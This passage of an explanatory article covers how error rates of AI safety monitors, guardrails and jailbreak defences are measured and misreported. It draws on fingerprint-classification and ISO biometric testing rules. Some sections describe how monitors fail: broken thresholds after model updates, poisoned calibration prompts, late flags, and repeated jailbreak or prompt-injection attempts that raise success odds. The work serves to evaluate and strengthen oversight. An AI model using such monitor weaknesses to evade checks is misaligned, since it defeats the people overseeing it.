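In the first row, the update doubled recall at the old threshold but did not make the probe better. After Shire and Kim reset the threshold to restore 1% false alarms, recall was 35.1%, slightly lower than before the update. In the second row, the update halved the probe's detections instead. AUROC hardly changed in either case, because the update moved harmful and benign scores together.

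The damage occurred in eight of the nine comparisons in the first group and three of the nine in the second. The first group consists mostly of updates from a base model to an instruction-tuned one, and the second mostly of updates between instruction-tuned models. The type of update might explain the difference, but Shire and Kim do not draw that conclusion because the input format also differed between the groups. They did not study any company's deployed system. A developer who retrains or recalibrates the probe with every release would avoid the problem.

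In a wider test across model layers, a check based on AUROC detected only 1.9% of the damaged cases. A better check rescores a stored set of benign prompts with the new model and estimates the false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of the scores. It detected 91.8% of the damaged cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target without new labels, but the stored prompts must be trustworthy. When ten in a thousand were high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset threshold caught less than 2% of harmful traffic.

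### Messages, steps, runs and users

A 1% false-alarm rate per step does not mean that 1% of an agent's runs are interrupted. If a benign run has n steps, the monitor wrongly flags each with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the rate per step is 1% and the steps are independent, the rate per run of 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. To keep the rate per run at 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.02%.

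Errors within a run are rarely independent. If an odd file name triggers the monitor at one step, it will probably do so again at the next. This concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs. In the extreme case, the monitor flags every step of 1% of the runs and none of the others, so the rate per run is also 1%. Without any assumption about dependence, the rate per run can be anywhere from p to np, or 1% to 50% here. Gao points out that more data on single steps cannot narrow this range, so the evaluator has to measure whole runs.

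Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 agent tasks with no attack present, which produced 339 benign tool outputs. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs and would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard, another detector, flagged almost the same share of outputs, 29.5%, but would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks, a difference that a comparison by output would miss.

Counting users instead of conversations has the same effect. Suppose the invented classifier's 10,000 conversations came from 1,000 users with ten conversations each. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per conversation would wrongly flag about 9.6% of benign users at least once. If the false alarms were all concentrated among the same few users, only about 1% of benign users would be flagged, but every one of their conversations would be. An operator who suspends accounts needs the rate per user,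 and one who pays reviewers by the conversation needs the rate per conversation.

Counting larger units also raises recall, partly by chance. A monitor that flagged 1% of steps at random would flag at least one step in 39.5% of harmful 50-step runs. It would also flag 39.5% of harmless runs of that length, which would show that it was no better than chance. A report that gave recall per run but false alarms per step would hide this, because it would list 39.5% recall beside a 1% false-alarm rate.

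Gao's agent test gave very different results for the two units. Each case consisted of ten attempts by the agent at the same task. A case counted as a detection if the monitor flagged any unsafe attempt and as a false alarm if it flagged any safe one, so a single case could count as both. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. With its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm limit per case, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because the test had fewer than the planned minimum of 40 such cases. The ten-attempt unit is also better suited to a system that retries tasks than to one that runs each task once.

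A developer can avoid the mismatch by calibrating the threshold on the unit whose false-alarm rate they want to control. *DreamGuard* takes the highest score in each safe run and sets its threshold from those maxima, so its false-alarm target applies to whole runs.

### Flags that come too late

A run-level score does not show when a guardrail flagged the run. In *DreamGuard*, the "safety rate" is the share of unsafe runs that the guardrail flags at any step. *DreamGuard* also reports how often the first flag came strictly before the first hazardous step. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark that covers data leaks and unauthorized access, the two measures rank the guardrails differently.

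| Guardrail | Unsafe runs flagged at any step | Flagged before the first hazardous step | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 85.1% | 6.0% | 32.5% |
| DreamGuard | 77.2% | 34.8% | 9.8% |
| TRACES | 72.8% | 48.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.7% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

PolicyGuard leads on the first measure and is close to last on the second. But the second measure is too strict for a guardrail that checks each action before it runs, because it excludes flags at the hazardous step, which still prevent the harm. DreamGuard's rate of timely flags is therefore between 34.8% and 77.2%. To calculate the exact rate, the developers would have to report flags at the hazardous step separately from flags after it.

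A classifier can also flag unsafe runs early by chance if it flags most runs. When DreamGuard's developers removed its memory of earlier steps, the share of unsafe runs it flagged before the hazard rose from 34.8% to 61.7%, but it also flagged 73.7% of benign runs.

Whether a flag raised after the harm should count depends on what the monitor is for. Such a flag can help a reviewer who reads logs to find abusive accounts or repair damage, but it comes too late for a guardrail meant to stop a money transfer.

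*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates detection from harm more directly. It measures how often a guardrail failed to intervene in attacks on a simulated household robot, and how often the robot caused the intended harm. RoboGuard failed to intervene in 82.1% of attacks, about twice the 40.0% for a text-only version of Llama Guard 3 Vision. The rates of harm differed little, at 23.9% with RoboGuard and 20.1% with Llama Guard, compared with 47.7% without a guardrail. Many attacks that the guardrails missed failed anyway because the robot could not carry them out. A more capable robot might turn more of the missed attacks into harm.

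### One attempt or many

The formula for repeated steps also applies to repeated attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, this chance is 40.1% after ten attempts and 99.4% after a hundred. A developer who reports only the 5% figure is reporting the risk from an attacker who tries once.

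Real attempts are not independent, and the error can go either way. The exact formula is

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

where p_j is the chance of success on attempt j if all the earlier ones failed. Some targets are much harder than others, and a target that has resisted ten attempts is probably one of the hard ones, so p_j tends to fall. An attacker who learns from each failure makes it rise. The table shows three invented cases that share a first-attempt success rate of 5%.

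| Attempts | All targets equally weak | One target in ten falls half the time, the rest never | Attacker's chance rises to 10% after the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 10.0% | 63.2% |

An evaluator can't calculate the ten-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate alone, and so has to measure both. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injections in web pages, does this for 1,024 attack cases per target. Its main attack success rate counts a case as successful if at least one attempt works, and a separate rate counts only the first attempt, before any revision.

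Defenders can get several attempts too. *BrowseSafe++* also reports a "union recall", which counts an attack as detected if the model flags it in at least one of three text versions of the page. This suits a product that checks all three versions, but the false-alarm rate needs to be calculated the same way. A benign page also gets three chances to trigger a flag, so the rate could be up to three times as high as for one version.

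Evaluators may also make several attempts and report the best. MTK's reference prompts are picked using a random seed, and the seed also affects other parts of the test. Tehabsim and colleagues compared 50 runs per model, each with a different seed. The seed in MTK's released settings ranked first by average AUROC for three models and second for the fourth. A typical seed would have given a lower score, though they draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the released one. For one model, recall on one family of attacks ranged from 0% to 100% across seeds, while average AUROC stayed fairly stable.

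A success criterion can also require every attempt to succeed. A model with a 97% chance of being right on a single attempt would have only an 86% chance of being right on five independent attempts in a row.

The "universal jailbreak" criterion applies this stricter rule to attackers by requiring a single approach to work across a range of forbidden questions. In 2024, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, and it published the result in January 2025. It gave them ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. No participant succeeded. Participants could still have succeeded on many individual questions, since an approach with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would work on all ten only 10.7% of the time. A public challenge in February 2025 had eight questions, and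 some participants got through all of them.

Counting only universal jailbreaks suits the threat Anthropic had in mind, in which somebody needs reliable help with many steps of a dangerous project. It overstates the system's safety if a single answer could do serious harm. A reader who takes "no universal jailbreak found" to mean "no jailbreak found" will overestimate the system.

### Comparing attack success rates

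Two studies can both report an "attack success rate" but differ in the number of attempts, the unit counted, how freely the attacker can adapt and the definition of success. The definition alone can change the rate by a large factor. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 model answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore describe their recall figures as measuring detection of attack prompts rather than the amount of harm prevented.

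Results from the same benchmark may not be comparable if its scoring code changes. In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) rescored identical recordings of two robot-control models with two versions of one benchmark's code. The benchmark totals a safety cost for each run, with lower being better. The older version gave average costs of 6.4 for π₀ and 3.9 for SmolVLA, while the newer one gave 1.1 and 15.3, reversing their order. The older code often recorded objects as fallen when nothing had touched them, and it added to the cost for this only when the robot completed its task, so the model that succeeded more often looked more dangerous.

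## Why did fingerprint classifiers need a second number beside accuracy?

Researchers who built automatic fingerprint classifiers in the 1990s could, like developers of safety classifiers, report higher accuracy by merging classes, accepting two labels or rejecting hard cases. But fingerprints are classified to shorten a database search, so researchers can calculate how much searching each lenient rule adds.

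### Sorting prints to shorten the search

An identification system has to check whether a new set of prints matches any set in a very large file. *Comparative Performance of Classification Methods for Fingerprints* (Candela and Chellappa, 1993), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how the FBI did this at the time. Technicians classified the prints on each new card by hand. A computer then compared the prints' minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, with those of stored cards in the same class, and an examiner checked the closest candidates. Without classification, the computer would have had to compare each new card with the whole file. *PCASYS* (Candela, Grother and colleagues, 1995), the guide to a NIST classification program, warns that this may take too much computation to be practical.

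Most automatic classifiers use five classes from a system that Edward Henry set up in 1899. The descriptions below follow *A Survey of Fingerprint Classification Part I*, by Galar, Derrac and colleagues. Candela and Chellappa used a summary of more than 22.2 million fingerprint cards to estimate how often each class occurs naturally.

| Class | Ridge pattern | Natural share |
|---|---|---|
| Arch | Ridges cross from one side to the other with a small bump | 3.7% |
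| Tented arch | Like an arch, but at least one ridge curves sharply | 2.9% |
| Left loop | Ridges enter from the left, curve back and leave on the left | 33.8% |
| Right loop | Ridges enter from the right, curve back and leave on the right | 31.7% |
| Whorl | At least one ridge makes a full turn around the center | 27.9% |

### Penetration rate and binning error

The penetration rate is the average share of the database that the system searches. The binning error, also called the pre-selection error, is the share of searches in which the right record lies outside the part searched. Both follow from the class shares and the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of true classes against assigned ones. Let pᵢ be the share of prints in class i, and cᵢⱼ the share of class-i prints that the classifier assigns to class j. If the stored prints are all in the right class and the system searches only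 the assigned class, then

penetration rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ cᵢⱼ pⱼ

binning error = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − cᵢᵢ)

A perfect classifier has no binning error, and its penetration rate is the sum of the squared shares:

0.037² + 0.029² + 0.338² + 0.317² + 0.279² = 0.295

Ri, Ri and Ji (2018) point out in *A Fingerprint Indexing Method Based on Minutia Descriptor and Clustering* that three of the five fingerprint classes contain almost all prints. Even perfect sorting therefore leaves 29.5% of the database to search, compared with 20% if the classes were equally common.

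A lower penetration rate saves time and also reduces false matches. Wayman (1999), in *Error rate equations for the general biometric system*, linked the error rates of large systems to their processing speed through this quantity. Suppose a database holds a million prints and each comparison has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match. A full search then produces at least one false match 63% of the time, and a search of 29.5% of the database does so 26% of the time. (The saving would be smaller if prints of the same class were more easily confused.)

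One real classifier, described in *A multichannel approach to fingerprint classification* (Jain, Prabhakar and Hong, 1999), measures how strongly the ridges run in each of four directions around a reference point. A nearest-neighbor method then picks the two most likely classes, and a neural network trained on that pair chooses between them. *Fingerprint Classification and Matching Using a Filterbank* (Prabhakar, 2001) gives the confusion matrix. Combining this matrix with the natural shares of the classes gives a binning error of 7.0% and a penetration rate of 28.6% (calculated here).

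That penetration rate is lower than the perfect classifier's 29.5%, but only because the real classifier puts some loops and whorls in the small arch classes, where the search covers few records and misses the right one. Like accuracy, the penetration rate is therefore not enough on its own. A classifier that called every print a tented arch would search only 2.9% of the database and miss the right record 97.1% of the time.

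Peralta, Triguero and colleagues (2017), in *On the use of convolutional neural networks for robust classification*, combine the two numbers by assuming that every misclassified print leads to a search of the whole database. If qᵢ is the accuracy for class i, the penetration rate for that class is

rᵢ = 1 − qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The paper prints a plus sign after the 1, but its published results follow from a minus. By this formula, the penetration rate of Jain and colleagues' classifier is 34.6% instead of 28.6%, and no binning error remains. Both figures are correct, so a penetration rate is hard to interpret unless the report states what happens after a failed search. The formula also leaves out people who aren't in the database. A system that widened every failed search would search the whole database for them, however well it had classified their prints.

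Binning error can also differ from one minus accuracy. If the same classifier sorted the stored prints, a mistake on a stored print does no harm if the classifier repeats it on the new print from that finger. Prabhakar tested this on 967 pairs of impressions, each pair from one finger. A nearest-neighbor classifier gave both impressions the same class in 82.6% of pairs, although its accuracy was 79.8%. Peralta and colleagues therefore score a print as correct when the classifier gives it the same class as the first impression of that finger, whatever the human label was.

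Using several fingers shortens the search much further, but each added finger is another chance for error. Candela and Chellappa note that sorting each of ten fingers into five classes divides a file into 9,765,625 (5¹⁰) possible groups. Their best classifier misclassified 7.2% of single prints. If those errors were independent, it would classify all ten prints on a card correctly only 47% of the time, and a search limited to the exact combination would miss most cards.

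### The cost of merging two classes

Jain and colleagues used NIST-4, a set of 4,000 images with two impressions of each of 2,000 fingers. They trained the classifier on half the fingers and tested it on the rest. The same classifier had an accuracy of 90% with five classes and 94.8% when arch and tented arch counted as one class. In Prabhakar's confusion matrix, 94 of the 197 errors were confusions between the two arch classes, and these are no longer errors when the two classes are merged.

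With perfect sorting, merging classes i and j raises the penetration rate by 2pᵢpⱼ, because each print in either class must now also be compared with the prints in the other.

| Perfect sorting into | Penetration, natural shares | Penetration, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Five classes | 29.5% | 20% |
| Four classes, arches merged | 29.7% | 28% |
| Four classes, loops merged | 50.9% | 28% |

Merging the two arch classes barely increases the average share of the database that must be searched, because both classes are rare. Merging the two loop classes would increase it by more than 21 percentage points. For a single search, the answer "arch or tented arch" leaves 6.6% of the database to search, while "left loop or right loop" leaves 65.5%. An accuracy score that accepts any answer containing the true class gives full credit for both.

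For the real classifier, merging the arches even lowers the penetration rate under Peralta and colleagues' rule, from 34.6% to 34.0%, because avoiding full searches saves more work than the larger arch class adds. Merging the loops would gain almost nothing, because the classifier confused left and right loops in only one of its 197 errors.

NIST-4 makes the gain in accuracy from merging the arches look larger than it would be in practice. NIST put equal numbers of each class in the database so that classifiers would have enough of the rare, difficult arches to learn from. The two arch classes therefore make up 40% of NIST-4 but only 6.6% of natural prints. Prabhakar reweighted the results by the natural shares and estimated an accuracy of 93.0% with five classes and 93.9% with four, which reduces the gain from 4.8 points to 0.9. As the last column of the table shows, a database with equal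 shares would also hide the difference between what is lost by merging the arches and what is lost by merging the loops.

A test on a more natural mix of prints supports the smaller estimate. Candela and colleagues ran PCASYS on 2,700 prints from NIST's later Special Database 14 and measured 210 errors, a rate of 7.78%. In 23 of these, the program confused arch with tented arch, so merging the two classes would have lowered the error rate to 6.93%. The program classified only 24 of the 84 tented arches correctly, a serious weakness that was not apparent from the overall rate. A developer could reasonably merge the arches for that reason, provided the report also gives the penetration rate.

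### Prints with two reference labels

About 17% of the prints in NIST-4 carry two reference labels because the experts disagreed about the class. Prabhakar counts an answer as correct if it matches either label, and describes this as common practice. With five classes, the nearest-neighbor classifier scored 85.4% when either label counted, but 79.8% when only the first did.

It is reasonable to accept either label for an ambiguous print, since a classifier shouldn't lose points for matching one expert's label rather than another's. But a search succeeds only if the stored print is in the class the system searches. An operator can store ambiguous prints under both labels, which prevents the miss but makes the classes larger. If the operator uses only one label, some answers scored as correct will lead to failed searches.

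Peralta and colleagues instead removed the 350 fingers with two labels, leaving 1,650. This avoids choosing a rule but makes the test easier. Of the 400 tented arches, only 123 remained, while each of the other classes lost fewer than 30 prints. An accuracy measured on the reduced set therefore can't be compared with one measured on all of NIST-4, even for the same classifier.

### Rejecting the uncertain prints

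The early NIST reports show how error falls as a classifier rejects more prints. Candela and Chellappa calculated a confidence value for each print, for example by subtracting the second-highest class score from the highest, and rejected prints below a threshold. They then plotted the error rate on the accepted prints (the selective risk) against the share rejected, with both weighted by natural class shares:

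error rate on accepted prints = Σᵢ pᵢ(wᵢ/400) / (1 − Σᵢ pᵢ(rᵢ/400))

Here wᵢ is the number of accepted prints of class i that the classifier got wrong, rᵢ is the number it rejected, and 400 is the number of test prints in each class. Candela and Chellappa's best classifier had an error rate of 7.2% with no rejections, and 3.2% on the accepted prints when it rejected 10%. Of every 100 prints, the number misclassified fell from 7.2 to 2.9, so the classifier would have got more than four of the ten rejected prints wrong. Candela and Chellappa state that somebody has to classify the rejected prints by hand.

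Both error rates are probably too low, because the training and test images were different impressions of the same fingers. Candela and colleagues later advised against this, since two impressions of one finger resemble each other more than two random prints do. They tested PCASYS on prints from people who were not in the training set and again plotted error against rejection. The curve showed that adding a second program to detect whorls lowered the error rate at every rejection rate, which a single accuracy figure could not have shown.

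Jain and colleagues raised accuracy from 90% to 96% with five classes, and from 94.8% to 97.8% with four, by rejecting a total of 32.5% of the images. The 90% and 94.8% figures already exclude the 1.8% of images on which reference-point detection failed. Rejection was less efficient here than in the NIST test. With five classes, the additional rejections removed about 31 of every 100 images, and the classifier would have been right on about 24 of those.

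If the system searched the whole database for each rejected print, even perfect sorting of the others would leave a penetration rate of

0.675 × 29.5% + 32.5% = 52.4%

This assumes the same rejection rate on natural prints, which may be too pessimistic because arches are rarer among them. Still, a system that accepted a few more errors could do much less searching. If people classified the rejected prints instead, the penetration rate would stay near 30%, but they would have to examine about a third of all prints.

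Peralta and colleagues report both accuracy and penetration, and the two measures can favor different classifiers. These results are for synthetic prints of varying quality, and the classifiers in the first two rows are of the same type but use different features.

| Method | Rejected | Accuracy | Penetration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and ridge features | 40.1% | 91.95% | 61.55% |
| Features from points where ridge direction changes abruptly | 0% | 88.16% | 39.38% |
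| Peralta and colleagues' neural network | 0% | 96.40% | 32.27% |

The first method is 3.8 points more accurate than the second but leaves far more of the database to search. Its accuracy also covers only fingers with no rejected impressions, while the penetration rate includes the extra searching that rejections cause.

### Two classes for uncertain prints

A classifier can also name a second class instead of rejecting the print. Prabhakar's nearest-neighbor method ranked the right class first for 85.4% of prints and second for another 12.6%, so it scores 98% if either answer counts. He points out that a system could search both of the top-ranked classes out of the five. Depending on the pair, it would search from 6.6% of the database, for the two arches, to 65.5%, for the two loops.

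In *Fingerprint Classification Based on Depth Neural Network*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2014) used a network to sort prints into four classes, treating all arches as one class, and assign a probability to each. The system also searches the second most likely class, but only if the highest probability is below a threshold. They tested this rule on 2,000 NIST-4 prints.

| Threshold | Prints given a second class | Classes searched per print | Accuracy |
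|---|---|---|---|
| No second class | 0 | 1.00 | 90.2% |
| 0.60 | 145 | 1.07 | 93.1% |
| 0.70 | 277 | 1.14 | 94.3% |
| 0.75 | 347 | 1.17 | 94.9% |
| 0.80 | 464 | 1.23 | 95.5% |
| 0.85 | 616 | 1.31 | 96.1% |
| 0.90 | 806 | 1.40 | 97.2% |
| 0.95 | 1,081 | 1.54 | 98.0% |
| 1.00 | 2,000 | 2.00 | 98.8% |

(The paper prints 1,801 for the 0.95 threshold, but its other columns add up to 1,081.) In the last row, every print gets two of the four classes. Always answering "arch or whorl" would score 60% under that rule, because those classes make up three-fifths of the test set.

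The abstract lists an accuracy of 93.1%, followed by second-class results of 96.1%, 97.2% and 98.0% from a different network. The 93.1% belongs to a larger network, tested after Wang and colleagues had removed 35 troublesome prints. The smaller network behind the second-class results had an accuracy of 90.2%, so the gain at the 0.95 threshold is nearly eight points, rather than the five that the abstract's figures imply. Removing the 35 prints was also lenient, because it raised the larger network's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.1%, which is possible only if the network had misclassified nearly all of them.

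Wang and colleagues report the number of class searches, which rises from 2,000 to 3,081 at the 0.95 threshold. Like the mean size of a prediction set, this figure is limited because it counts a search of the arches the same as a search of the left loops. With natural class shares, searching a second class adds between 6.6% and 33.8% of the database. If 54% of natural prints received a second class, the penetration rate would rise by 4 to 18 percentage points. The increase may be near the low end, since the network mostly confused arches and loops, and a loop whose second class is "arch" adds only 6.6%. The classification does not require a huge amount of computation, as Wang and colleagues say, but the extra searches add work for the matcher.

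### Curves of error against penetration

Fixed classes give the operator little control over the length of a search. Fingerprint indexing methods instead compare a few simple features of the new print with those of every stored print and rank the stored prints by similarity. A slower, more accurate matcher then checks them in that order. Ri and colleagues describe the two steps as successive stages of matching. The operator can stop after 1% of the database or after 20%, so each method has a range of penetration rates and binning errors.

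By the late 1990s, researchers were studying the two numbers together. Slides from NIST on the history of biometric testing list "bin error v. penetration rates" among the subjects of the US National Biometric Test Center, which operated from 1997 to 2000. BioLab's *Benchmark area*, a web page from a biometrics laboratory at the University of Bologna, gives a current procedure for indexing methods:

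1. The method indexes a database of 10,000 or 50,000 prints.
2. It searches for 100 or 500 new prints, each with one match in the database, and returns a ranked list for each.
3. The evaluators cut the lists off at a maximum length, from 1% to 100% of the database.
4. At each cut-off, they calculate the share of prints whose match is missing from the list and the average length of the lists, then plot one against the other.

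Random searching would give a straight line on this graph, because searching a random 30% of the database finds the right record 30% of the time. Perfect sorting into five classes gives a single point, at zero error and 29.5% penetration. An indexing method improves on perfect sorting if its curve reaches zero error at a lower penetration. Under a lenient rule, a method can lower its error by returning longer lists, but the graph also shows the resulting increase in penetration.

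BioLab also reports the lowest penetration rates at which the error is at most 1% and at most 0.1%. The benchmark's 500 searches are too few for the stricter figure, because a single miss is already an error of 0.2%, and a method meets the 0.1% limit only if it has no misses. Even then, its true error rate could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, and that bound doesn't account for the evaluators having chosen the cut-off on the same searches.

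For readers who want a single number, BioLab reports the average share of the database an ideal matcher would search, working down the list and stopping at the right record. The search can continue through the whole database, so a poor ranking leads to more searching, never to a missed record. But because the ideal matcher never accepts a wrong print or overlooks the right one, this number leaves out the second stage's mistakes, as did the score that assumed a perfect reviewer for deferred conversations.

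## What do biometric testing rules require to be reported?

A real search system has no ideal matcher like BioLab's. It can fail when capturing a print, choosing which part of the database to search, or comparing two prints. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) gives formulas that combine these failures. Mansfield and Wayman wrote the guide for Britain's Biometrics Working Group because two decades of device tests had followed conflicting protocols, sometimes within one organization.

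### Comparisons and transactions

A comparison checks one new sample against one stored record. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that wrongly result in a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between a person's sample and their own record that wrongly result in a non-match.

A transaction is everything a user does to get one decision, which may take several attempts. Its error rates, the false accept rate (FAR) and the false reject rate (FRR), also account for failures to acquire (FTA), when the system cannot capture a usable sample. Someone whose worn fingertip gives no usable image therefore counts toward the false reject rate but not the false non-match rate.

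For a system that accepts a user after one successful match, Mansfield and Wayman give a formula for each rate. With PR as the penetration rate, the false accept rate is

FAR = PR × FMR × (1 − FTA)

An impostor gets in only if the system captures the sample, searches the part of the database that holds the targeted record, and then makes a false match. With BER as the binning error rate, the false reject rate is

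FRR = FTA + BER × (1 − FTA) + FNMR × (1 − FTA) × (1 − BER)

A genuine user can fail at three points in turn, and each term counts only the users who got past the earlier points.

Take the fingerprint classifier of Jain and colleagues, which failed to find a reference point in 1.8% of images and had a binning error of 7.0% and a penetration rate of 28.6%. Add an invented matcher with a false non-match rate of 3% and a false match rate of 0.01%. Then

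FRR = 0.018 + 0.070 × 0.982 + 0.03 × 0.982 × 0.930 = 11.4%

FAR = 0.286 × 0.0001 × 0.982 = 0.0028%

Of 1,000 genuine users, the system rejects 18 for lack of a usable image, 69 because it searches the wrong class, and 27 because the matcher fails. A vendor who quoted only the matcher's 3% failure rate would leave out more than three quarters of the rejections. If the system skipped classification and searched every class, the false reject rate would fall to 4.7% and the false accept rate would rise to 0.0098%.

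That comparison makes classification look slightly better than it is, because a matcher may confuse prints of the same class more often than prints of different classes. Mansfield and Wayman therefore advise testers of large fingerprint systems to compare impostors only with prints of the same class.

The second formula also fits a two-stage safety monitor. FTA is then the share of harmful cases that get no usable verdict and pass through. BER is the share of the other harmful cases that the first stage clears, and FNMR is the share of those not cleared by the first stage that the second stage clears.

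Neither formula covers repeated attempts. If a system allows three tries and each fails independently 3% of the time, it rejects 0.0027% of genuine users, but if the same 3% of people fail every time, it rejects 3%. Mansfield and Wayman average error rates over users instead of attempts, because people who need many tries would otherwise have too much weight.

For systems that divide up the database, the rules also call for a plot of binning error against penetration. The tester can reuse the stored samples from the main test to make this plot, and if the algorithm has an adjustable setting, each value adds a point to the curve. For comparing whole systems, the rules favor a plot of false rejects against false accepts, which includes the capture and binning errors.

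### What the international standard requires

The 2002 guide gave advice, and the current rules are in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), Part 1 of international standard 19795. Following the standard is voluntary, but a tester who claims to conform must meet every provision worded with "shall". Provisions worded with "should" are recommendations, and annexes labelled "informative" offer only guidance.

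Biometric testing rules require testers to leave failures to acquire, where the system captures no usable sample, out of the match and non-match rates but include them in the accept and reject rates. Some evaluators of guard models count unusable verdicts as errors, and others leave them out. Applying the same rule would mean calculating both rates and giving them different names.

The table lists the main provisions for systems that search a database. It includes some terms that the next two sections explain.

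| Item in the report | Status |
|---|---|
| False-positive and false-negative identification rates, over the thresholds and ranks tested | Required |
| Number of enrolled records | Required |
| Failure-to-enroll and failure-to-acquire rates | Required, or a statement that they are unknown |
| Thresholds used, and abnormal cases excluded from the analysis | Required |
| Computing workload and accuracy, when comparing methods meant to save computing without losing accuracy | Required |
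| Pre-selection error and penetration rate in such a comparison | Recommended |
| Selectivity, closed-set results, search times | Optional |
| Plot of pre-selection error against penetration | Informative annex |

The rule about exclusions matters because removing cases can change a ranking as well as a rate. NIST (2021) removed unusable pictures from its face recognition test, including profile views, tattoos of faces and faces printed on T-shirts. Miss rates fell for every algorithm, and they fell further when the database held only each person's recent photo than when it held all their photos. As a result, the recent-photo database went from being the less accurate of the two to the more accurate.

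ISO/IEC also discourages single-number summaries, and names the area under the ROC curve as an example. A tester who still wants an overall figure must base it on how the system will operate, including the consequences of its errors, and must report the method. Most F1 and AUROC averages in guardrail papers would fail the first condition, since they don't reflect the consequences of errors for a particular operator.

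The standard is less firm about uncertainty. Testers must estimate it, but the table of test details lists reporting the estimate as optional.

### People whom the system cannot enroll

A vendor can lower a matcher's error rates by refusing to enroll people with poor fingerprints. According to the standard, stricter quality requirements at enrollment raise the failure-to-enroll rate and improve later comparisons. Deferring hard cases and scoring only the rest has the same effect.

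Generalized error rates put these people back into the calculation. The usual method treats them as if they had enrolled but never matched their own record. With FTE as the failure-to-enroll rate, and one attempt per transaction,

generalized FRR = FTE + (1 − FTE) × FTA + (1 − FTE) × (1 − FTA) × FNMR

Suppose one system enrolls everybody and another turns away one person in twenty.

| Invented system | Fails to enroll | Fails to acquire | False non-match rate | Generalized false reject rate |
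|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolls everybody | 0% | 1% | 4% | 5.0% |
| Turns away poor prints | 5% | 1% | 2% | 7.8% |

The second system's matcher makes half as many errors, but the system as a whole fails more people.

The generalized false accept rate moves the other way. In a test that compares everybody with everybody else,

generalized FAR = FMR × (1 − FTA) × (1 − FTE)²

because a false match can happen only if both people managed to enroll. A system that enrolled nobody would have a generalized false accept rate of zero and a generalized false reject rate of 100%, so the two rates have to appear together. The formula also depends on the test. If the tester starts from a stored collection of reference images and probe images, (1 − FTE) is not squared.

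Generalized rates are optional for systems that verify a claimed identity, though the standard recommends them for comparing systems that fail to enroll or capture people at different rates. Testers who use them must report how they generalized the rates.

### Errors in a database search

A search of a database can miss in more ways than a one-to-one check. The false-negative identification rate, FNIR(N, R, T), is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right record. N is the number of enrolled records, R is the lowest rank that counts, and T is the score a candidate must exceed:

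FNIR(N, R, T) = searches with the right record ranked below R or scoring T or less / all searches for enrolled people

The standard requires testers to declare the three values in brackets, which are part of the success criterion. Suppose that in 1,000 searches for enrolled people, the right record ranks first with a score above the threshold 900 times, first with a score below the threshold 50 times, between second and twentieth 30 times, and below twentieth 20 times. The miss rate is 10% if the record must rank first and pass the threshold, 5% if it only has to rank first, and 2% if it can appear anywhere in the top 20.

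The false-positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T), is the share of searches for unenrolled people that return any candidate. It has no meaning for a system that always returns 20 names, because every search for an unenrolled person returns 20 wrong names. The 2% miss rate therefore has no matching false-positive rate, and achieving it takes up the time of whoever reads the lists.

Selectivity is the average number of candidates above the threshold in a search for somebody who is not enrolled. Two systems can both have a selectivity of 0.2 but different false positive identification rates (FPIRs). If one returns 20 wrong candidates in 1% of these searches and none in the rest, its FPIR is 1%. If the other returns a single wrong candidate in 20% of them, its FPIR is 20%.

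The size of the database affects false positives strongly. If comparisons are independent,

FPIR = (1 − FTA) × (1 − (1 − FMR)^N)

To keep FPIR at 0.1% in a database of 12 million people, the matcher would need a false match rate of about one in 12 billion. Some search methods do not follow this formula. According to the standard, their FPIR can stay fixed as the database grows while the miss rate rises, because similar-looking strangers rank above the correct record.

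The cumulative match characteristic curve plots the share of searches that find the right record within the top R candidates, for each R and with no threshold. This is the same measure as top-k accuracy. The curve comes from a closed-set test, in which everyone searched for is in the database, so it does not measure false positives. The standard makes closed-set results optional and requires identification tests to include people who are not enrolled. Like a closed-set test, a guardrail benchmark made up entirely of harmful prompts cannot measure false positives.

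Even for closed-set results, ISO/IEC prefers a plot of the miss rate. In an example with about 691,000 enrolled people, the two best algorithms put the right record first in 97% and 95% of searches. The difference is much easier to see when these results are given as miss rates of 3% and 5%.

### The cost of pre-selection

Annex D of the standard covers systems that narrow the database before the main comparison. It proposes three measures: pre-selection error, penetration rate, and computing workload as the database grows. For fixed classes such as loops and whorls, it gives

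workload = N × p × C + c + l

and for a quick first comparison with every stored record,

workload = N × p × C + N × c + l

Here p is the penetration rate, C is the computation needed for one full comparison, and l is the computation needed to produce the candidate list. In the first formula, c is the computation needed to classify the new sample once, and in the second it is the computation needed for one quick comparison.

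Suppose a database holds a million records and a quick comparison takes a hundredth of the work of a full one. Ignoring l, the workload, measured in full comparisons, is as follows.

| Penetration rate | Full comparisons | Quick comparisons | Total workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

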